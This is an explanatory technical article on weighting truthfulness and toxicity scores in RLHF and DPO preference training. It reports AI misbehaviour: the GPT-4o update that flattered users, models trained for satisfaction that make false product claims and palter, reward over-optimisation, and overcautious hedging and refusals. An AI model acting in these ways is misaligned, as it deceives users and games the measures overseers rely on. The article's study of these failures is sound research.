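# Adding truthfulness and toxicity scores to preference training, and how to weight them

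## How preference training works and where a measured score enters it

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it produces answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and usually also a round of training on example answers. It uses preference data, in which each record contains two answers to the same prompt and shows which one a person or a second model marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that these records are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the approach from control problems through summarisation and instruction-following to ChatGPT, whose release made it widely known.

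People sometimes prefer answers that are false or harmful. A reader who does not know the date of a treaty may well choose a confident answer with the wrong date over a hedged answer with the right one. Developers can measure truthfulness, toxicity or some other property separately and add the score to the training objective, but they must then choose a weight, which sets how much a unit of that score counts relative to a unit of preference. The effect of the weight depends on how preference training turns comparisons into numbers.

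### From comparisons to a preference reward

The usual statistical model of comparisons goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In its language-model form it gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats", and the preference reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how much people like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer beats the other. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the better-liked answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

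Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. Training minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that won, $y^-$ the answer that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the preference data. The loss falls as the model puts the winners further above the losers.

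These formulas use only the differences between rewards. If a developer adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, no predicted preference changes, so a reward of 1.3 carries no information on its own. The spread of the rewards is informative, and it partly reflects how consistent the judges were. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the reward difference in the model by a noise scale, so that a real difference in quality affects the label less when the noise is larger. The standard formula fixes that scale at 1, so the noise changes the spread of the rewards instead. Judges who often disagree therefore produce rewards that are closer together than those from judges who nearly always agree, even when both groups rank the answers identically. The noise can be considerable. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000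 labels at random from this model, 33.6% contradicted the underlying rewards.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model itself. The language model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The objective is

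$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has drifted from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

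The fraction inside the logarithm, written $\rho_\pi(x,y)$, is the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, each time the policy produces it. The penalty is largest for answers that the reference model would almost never have given. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and that the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

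The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and everything that follows about weights depends on it. Let $s(x,y)$ stand for any score to be maximised; in plain RLHF, $s = r$. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting these definitions into the objective for a single prompt gives

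$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_\pi(x,y)\big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Actual training only approximates $\pi^*$, since a network has limited capacity and learns from a limited sample of answers.

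### Direct preference optimisation

Summing over every possible answer to compute $Z(x)$ is out of the question in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy. They solved the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

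The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\pi(x,y^+)}{\rho_\pi(x,y^-)}\right)\right]$$

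Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or exceeded RLHF at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment.

This simplification makes it harder to add a measured score. In RLHF, a developer can add the score to the reward, but DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers and a record of which answer won, so the score has to enter another way. For example, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed including it as a margin inside $\sigma$.

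### Adding an outcome metric

An outcome metric is a score for one named property of an answer. A classifier can estimate the probability that a text is toxic. A fact-checker can split an answer into claims and report the share that a source supports. For some properties, a simple rule is enough. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software, and a program gave each output 1 point if it followed the required format and 0 otherwise. When neither a rule nor a classifier works, developers often have another language model judge the answer. Lambert uses the similar term "outcome reward model" for something narrower, a model trained to predict at each token whether an answer is correct.

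Developers may add such a score because the property is rare in the preference data, because users and designers disagree about it, or because it doesn't reduce to a choice between two answers. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gives reading level as an example. A formula can grade any text for readability, while teaching the same grading through comparisons would require costly labelling.

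The simplest combined objective, meaning one that uses both preference and an outcome metric, replaces $r$ with $r + wR$. Here $R(x,y)$ is the outcome metric, scored so that higher is better, and $w$ is its weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) + w\,R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The derivation above holds for any score, so with $s = r + wR$ the best policy is

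$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + w\,R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Badrinath and colleagues reach the same form. They subtract the metric's expected value for the prompt, but the normaliser absorbs this shift. They also group the factors $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{wR/\beta}$, whose product is the best policy for the metric alone. Adding a metric therefore has the same effect as running ordinary preference training from a reference model already tilted towards high-scoring answers.

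### A worked example

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a factual question, and the reference model gives each the same probability. Answer A is fluent and false, answer B is correct but hedged, and answer C is "I don't know". People like A best, so the preference rewards $r$ are 2, 1 and 0. The metric $R$ is 1 for an answer without false claims and 0 for any other, so B and C score 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a weight $w$ on the metric, each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r+wR}$. At $w = 1$, the three terms are $e^2$, $e^2$ and $e^1$, which give probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

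| Answer | $r$ | $R$ | Share at $w=0$ | Share at $w=1$ | Share at $w=2$ | Share at $w=2$, every $r$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent, false | 2 | 0 | 67% | 42% | 21% | 47% |
| B: correct, hedged | 1 | 1 | 24% | 42% | 58% | 47% |
| C: "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 9% | 16% | 21% | 6% |

With preference alone, the model gives the false answer (A) two times in three. A weight of 1 makes A and the correct answer (B) equally likely, and a weight of 2 makes B the most common. The weight of 2 also raises the share of abstentions (C) from 9% to 21%, although people like C least, because the metric gives a correct answer and no answer the same score. Only the preference reward separates B from C, so B stays $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as C at every weight, and C picks up about 27% of whatever A loses. Even an enormous weight would leave C at about 27%. A developer who tracked only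 the share of false answers would see it fall from 67% to 21% and could miss that the model now declines to answer a fifth of the time.

The last column shows how much the weight depends on the scale of the other score. Doubling every preference reward leaves the ranking of the answers as it was, but $w = 2$ now produces the same tie between A and B that $w = 1$ produced before. The tie falls at

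$$w = \frac{r_A - r_B}{R_B - R_A}$$

which is the lead in preference divided by the lead in the metric. With the original rewards, $w = 1$ sets the step from false to correct equal to the step from a 50% to a 73% chance of winning a comparison. With doubled rewards, people choose A over B 88% of the time, and the metric needs twice the weight to offset that. Rescaling the metric has the opposite effect: if a fact-checker reports percentages from 0 to 100 instead of fractions from 0 to 1, the weight must shrink a hundredfold to leave the policy unchanged.

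The weight at which A and B tie also changes when their reference probabilities are unequal. If the reference model were eight times as likely to give A as B, they would tie at a weight of $1 + \beta \log 8$, or about 3.1 at $\beta = 1$. A model that strongly tends to state falsehoods before preference training needs a larger weight, or a smaller penalty for drift, than one that doesn't.

### Putting scores on a common scale

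A weight is therefore hard to interpret without the scales of its scores, which differ widely in practice. In the tool-calling task of Liu and colleagues, the format score runs from 0 to 1 and the score for correct calls from −3 to 3, so equal weights give correctness six times the range. How the weights are written also matters. Zhou and colleagues use weights that sum to 1, which turns the score into $(1-v)\,r + v\,R$. At $v = 0.5$ the two scores count equally, as they do at $w = 1$, but both are half as large relative to the KL penalty. The shares in the example would then be 38%, 38% and 23% instead of 42%, 42% and 16%, so the model would abstain more and move less from the reference model.

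A common remedy is to divide each score by its own spread before weighting it. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combined a score for covering the right topics with a score for length. It weighted each by one over its standard deviation in a batch of about 5% of the training set, then doubled the topic weight to reflect its importance. After the division, doubling the weight makes a typical difference in topic coverage count twice as much as a typical difference in length. The choice to double it was a judgement guided by performance on a development set.

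*SAW* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to compare scores with different numerical scales. This works for a metric with a true zero, but it is doubtful for a preference reward, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward changes the mean, and therefore the coefficient, without changing the preferences.

Normalising also does not remove overlap between the scores. If annotators already mark down insults, a preference reward and a toxicity score will partly measure the same thing, and their sum counts the shared part twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) gives the effective weights on the scores' uncorrelated components as $\Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ lists the chosen weights and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between the scores. With a correlation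 of 0.8 and chosen weights of 2 and 1, the effective weights are about 2.24 and 1.79, so the intended 2:1 ratio becomes 5:4.

### Sums, products, constraints and new labels

The weighted sum is one form of scalarisation, turning several scores into one number to maximise. In a sum, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two Bradley–Terry rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each property. Another beats it 99% of the time on the second property but only 45% on the first. The two answers have the same summed reward, so training favours neither.

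Multiplying the two probabilities favours balanced answers, because a low value on either property lowers the product. Constrained training sets a minimum for the metric and maximises preference among the policies that meet it. Relabelling keeps the training method the same and uses the metric to choose which answer in a pair is labelled the winner.

### The Pareto front

The right weight is seldom obvious, so researchers often train several models at different weights and compare them. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no score can rise without another falling. In the worked example, moving from $w = 0$ to $w = 2$ raises the average metric from 0.33 to 0.79 and lowers the average preference reward from 1.58 to 1.00, so the choice between the two policies depends on which score matters more. A method improves on another when its models lie beyond the other's front, giving more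 truthfulness at the same preference reward or more preference reward at the same truthfulness.

Such comparisons need to account for drift from the reference model. A policy that always gave answer B would earn an average preference reward of 1.00, the same as the policy at $w = 2$, and a perfect metric score. But its KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.10, compared with 0.12 for the policy at $w = 2$, and with $\beta = 1$ the penalty outweighs the gain. A plot of preference against truthfulness can therefore make a method look better simply because its models drifted further.

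### Over-optimisation

Every score in a combined objective is a proxy for a goal. Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that it stops tracking that goal. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores higher even on new prompts, but the higher scores no longer reflect progress towards the goal.

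Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a substitute for human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true, or "gold", standard and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the score that the policy was trained on kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

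$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and beyond that point further training does harm. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. DPO offers no escape: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard.

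The KL penalty is popular, but it is unclear how much it helps. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy drifted but did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given amount of drift. Of the two claims, Gao and colleagues' is the direct measurement, but they warn that it may depend on training settings, so the question is open.

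In the newest results, Aouad and colleagues show that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence. $K$ should therefore grow in line with $\log M$, because a value well above $\log M$ risks over-optimisation and one well below it wastes data. Their experiments varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, although $\log M$ itself explained almost as much (99.0%). Returns diminish steeply in either case. Under the square-root rule, 500 times as many comparisons support a gain only about 40% larger.

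An outcome metric can fail in the same way, and a larger weight makes training amplify its errors more. If a classifier or fact-checker wrongly gives some kind of answer an extra half point, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.5\,w/\beta}$. With $w = 2$, that factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

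## What preference alone does to truthfulness: InstructGPT and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which became the default for its business customers in January 2022, were more truthful than their predecessor GPT-3, although their training objective didn't include a score for truthfulness. In contrast, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and endorsed their mistakes. An added metric has to improve on the results of preference training alone, and those results differed greatly between these two cases.

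### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI taught it to follow requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, or demonstrations, for most of some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 0.02. For the final version, OpenAI added to the objective 27.8 times the log-probability of text from GPT-3's original training data, which preserved skills such as reading comprehension that preference training otherwise eroded. The objective had no term for truthfulness or toxicity, so $w = 0$.

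OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were "what we really care about". A helpful but false answer could therefore win a comparison in training that it would lose in the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues left training with the evaluation's priorities for later work because it would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests, which could lead it to refuse innocuous ones too.

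Truthfulness still influenced the preference data. OpenAI asked its contractors to take truthfulness into account and to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. It had selected them partly for how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3, at 21% against 41%. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs that add information missing from the input, in tasks such as summarising a supplied text. The charts in OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, show a rate of 17% for InstructGPT and also include the intermediate model, which was trained only on demonstrations. The table takes its hallucination figures from those charts and its other figures from the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

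| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all model sizes | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

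The first row doesn't fit well with the usual reading of InstructGPT. Training on demonstrations alone cut hallucination to 8%, and the models that also went through preference training hallucinated twice as often. The comparison isn't exact, because the demonstration-only model made 16 passes over the examples, while reinforcement learning started from a model that had made two. Even so, these figures offer no evidence that preference training reduced hallucination more than demonstrations alone did.

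TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, gives the opposite result. Training on demonstrations raised the share of true answers to 52% but barely changed the share that were both true and informative, so nearly all of the gain came from answers that told the reader little. Preference training raised the true and informative share to 69%. This is the best evidence here that good preference data can be enough, because the model became more truthful without relying on non-answers. The effect depended on model size. When people rated the answers, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

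Toxicity hardly changed unless the prompt mentioned it. The scores come from Perspective API, an automatic classifier, and OpenAI deliberately included many toxic prompts in the test. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be offensive. Training had made it follow both instructions more closely, as one would expect when the contractors put helpfulness first.

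The instruction to reward uncertainty probably also made InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned to score them higher.

### The GPT-4o update

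OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the GPT-4o update. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, but it also fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

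By April 2025, OpenAI was training its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. That month's update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike the preference data described so far, these ratings come from users who judge a single answer without comparing it to another and without instructions on what to value. OpenAI writes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

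This can happen even if nobody lowers the weight on the old signal. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and three changes to training each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead, but all three together put it 0.2 points behind. OpenAI diagnosed a similar problem in the update, which combined new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

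OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update. These tests measure much the same thing as the thumbs signal, so they were poorly suited to showing that users were approving of the wrong behaviour. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process to check their impressions against, and it released the update based on the users' reactions.

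How much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown, because OpenAI's account gives no weights and no experiment that removes one change at a time. OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an "early assessment". The case does show that a developer can add a signal of user approval, find that users in tests approve of the model, and still ship a worse one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI had proposed giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would still measure what users like, only later. In the fuller account, it adds sycophancy tests and commits to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

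### Training for satisfaction alone

A controlled experiment can separate causes that were mixed together in the GPT-4o update. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the main setting, a simulated shop, the assistant knows some or all of the products' features, while the customer sees only the prices. An evaluator measures satisfaction by rating each response, with 5 as the top mark. After training, more than 80% of responses earned a 5, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

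False claims rose as well. When Llama-3-8b had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had that feature 21% of the time before RLHF and 85% afterwards. When its data showed that the feature was missing, the rate of this claim rose from 12% to 68%.

The training did not seem to confuse the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability $p$ that it assigned to a statement, and recorded whether its answer to the customer asserted that statement ($y = 1$) or denied it ($y = 0$). Their index of indifference to truth is

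$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(p, y)|$$

which is 0 when the claims follow the probabilities closely and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. The model could often still pick out the right answer when questioned directly, but what it told customers depended on that answer much less.

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading speech. Empty rhetoric is fluent text without substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid commitment. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Unverified claims are assertions without support. The first three columns of figures in the table show how much more often each kind appeared after RLHF, in the shop and in two broader test sets. The last column gives the estimated effect of each kind on the customer's payoff, with the other three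 held constant.

| Kind of speech | Shop | Advice by AI assistants | Political questions | Effect on payoff, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% | −0.58 → −0.53 |

Paltering increased most in the shop and also became the most damaging. A fact-checker that scores claims one at a time would miss much of it, because each statement can be true.

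The direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size. The language model that did the classifying, o3-mini, agreed with the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, but the judges agreed only weakly with one another. The shop is also close to a worst case, since customers cannot check what they are told and a pleasing lie gets a high rating. In the two broader test sets, the increases were between 4% and 10%.

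### When preference training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For a prompt that expresses such a belief, divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Since the best policy reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

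$$\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}, \qquad m_g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y \text{ in group } g\right]$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when this ratio exceeds 1, a special case of a covariance law that covers any behaviour. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength; the formulas here keep it as the strength.)

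Under a very strong KL penalty, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average than corrections. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers, and the effect on agreement can reverse. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 3, for an average of 0.3. Training at $\beta = 2$ lowers the odds of agreement by 18%, but training at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies them by 5.6. A developer who tested only $\beta = 2$ would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

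The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins such a comparison. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, the average reward is higher for agreeing answers if and only if this bias is positive. When the fit is imperfect, the bias must also outweigh the fitting error.

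The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win doesn't show whether the reward favours agreement. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. Raters who mildly prefer agreement in most cases can still produce a truthful reward if they reject it consistently enough in the worst ones.

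To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, which helps explain how preference training can improve truthfulness on some tests while making sycophancy worse on a large minority of prompts.

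The proposed correction subtracts a penalty for agreeing with a false belief:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. This is a combined objective with $A$ as its outcome metric, and the weight is set by the requirement that the trained model agree no more often than the reference model did. In the example above, $\lambda$ is 0 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.86 at $\beta = 0.5$. Of all policies that meet the requirement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one weight for all prompts, because a separate weight for each would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts.

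They did not train a model with the correction. The correction needs a detector that recognises agreement, including implicit agreement, and training would exploit the detector's errors. It also doesn't remove any sycophancy the reference model already had.

### How stable the ratings are

Formulas like these assume that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite a long record of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about. They also looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar content. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

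In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the corresponding figure is 36%. This overstates the problem because it includes pairs of prompts that do differ in harm. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The whole analysis used only seven pairs of prompts.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistency was not random noise. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A harm classifier trained on such ratings would therefore depend on which annotators the developer kept, which matters for outcome metrics as well as preference rewards. Whether filtering produces a better reward model is an open question. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be steadier when one answer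 is clearly better.

### Why InstructGPT came out better

The most obvious difference is who rated the answers. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions as they worked. The contractors usually judged answers to other people's prompts, whereas ChatGPT users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a person who holds a misconception will tend to favour the answer that agrees with it. If they are right, rewards learned from users' ratings of their own conversations should encourage sycophancy more than rewards learned from independent raters.

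Raters also differed in what they could verify, but this difference fits InstructGPT's own results poorly as an explanation. A contractor with a source text can spot an invented detail in a summary, while the customers in the simulated shop could check only a price. Yet on tasks with a supplied text, InstructGPT hallucinated more than the model trained on demonstrations alone, and preference training brought a large gain on TruthfulQA, where the questions come with no source.

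The two models also started from very different points. GPT-3 had never been trained to answer questions as an assistant and gave true and informative answers to only a quarter of TruthfulQA, so almost any competent training could have improved it. GPT-4o had already been through several rounds of training before the April update went wrong. None of these studies changed the raters while keeping the model, prompts and training method fixed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. A fair test of an added metric therefore trains the same model on the same preference data with and without the metric. Comparing against a model trained on neither demonstrations nor preferences, such as GPT-3, would overstate the metric's effect by including the gains from both.

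## A toxicity classifier added to preference optimisation

A toxicity score can enter DPO-style training in at least two ways. The margin method MODPO (Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization; Zhou et al., 2023) uses the score to change how far training separates the two answers in a pair. Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), first published under another name in *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), leaves the preference loss alone and adds a term that raises the probability of answers scored as less toxic. When UPO's developers compared the two methods, UPO produced less toxic answers than preference training alone, while MODPO made little difference.

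### MODPO: the metric as a margin

MODPO's derivation starts from the best policy for the weighted sum $r + wR$. As in DPO, that policy reveals the score it maximises:

$$r(x,y) + w\,R(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Moving $wR$ to the right-hand side isolates the preference reward. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels again, which leaves the loss

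$$L_{\text{MODPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\pi(x,y^+)}{\rho_\pi(x,y^-)} - w\,\big[R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big]\right)\right]$$

The last term is the margin. If the preferred answer is less toxic and the margin is 2, the policy must favour that answer by 2 more than under DPO to reach the same loss. If the preferred answer is more toxic, the margin is negative and the loss starts out low, so training separates the two answers less.

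Zhou and colleagues put weight $v$ on the metric and $1-v$ on preference, so $w$ equals $v/(1-v)$ and the KL penalty has an effective strength of $\beta/(1-v)$. Raising $v$ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore increases $w$ from 1 to 9, but it also makes the penalty five times as strong, which holds the model closer to its starting point.

### MODPO's own results

For their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to provocative prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The metric was a reward learned from the harmlessness labels. In a controlled version, two public reward models replaced the human labellers and also graded the results. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum. MODPO did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning did slightly better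 on harmlessness, possibly because a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to reply. When humans provided the labels and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the results, MODPO's advantage was marginal.

The saving in computation was much clearer. Excluding reward model training, MODPO needed 4.0 GPU-hours per model, while reinforcement learning needed 13.8. In a second experiment with longer answers, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0.

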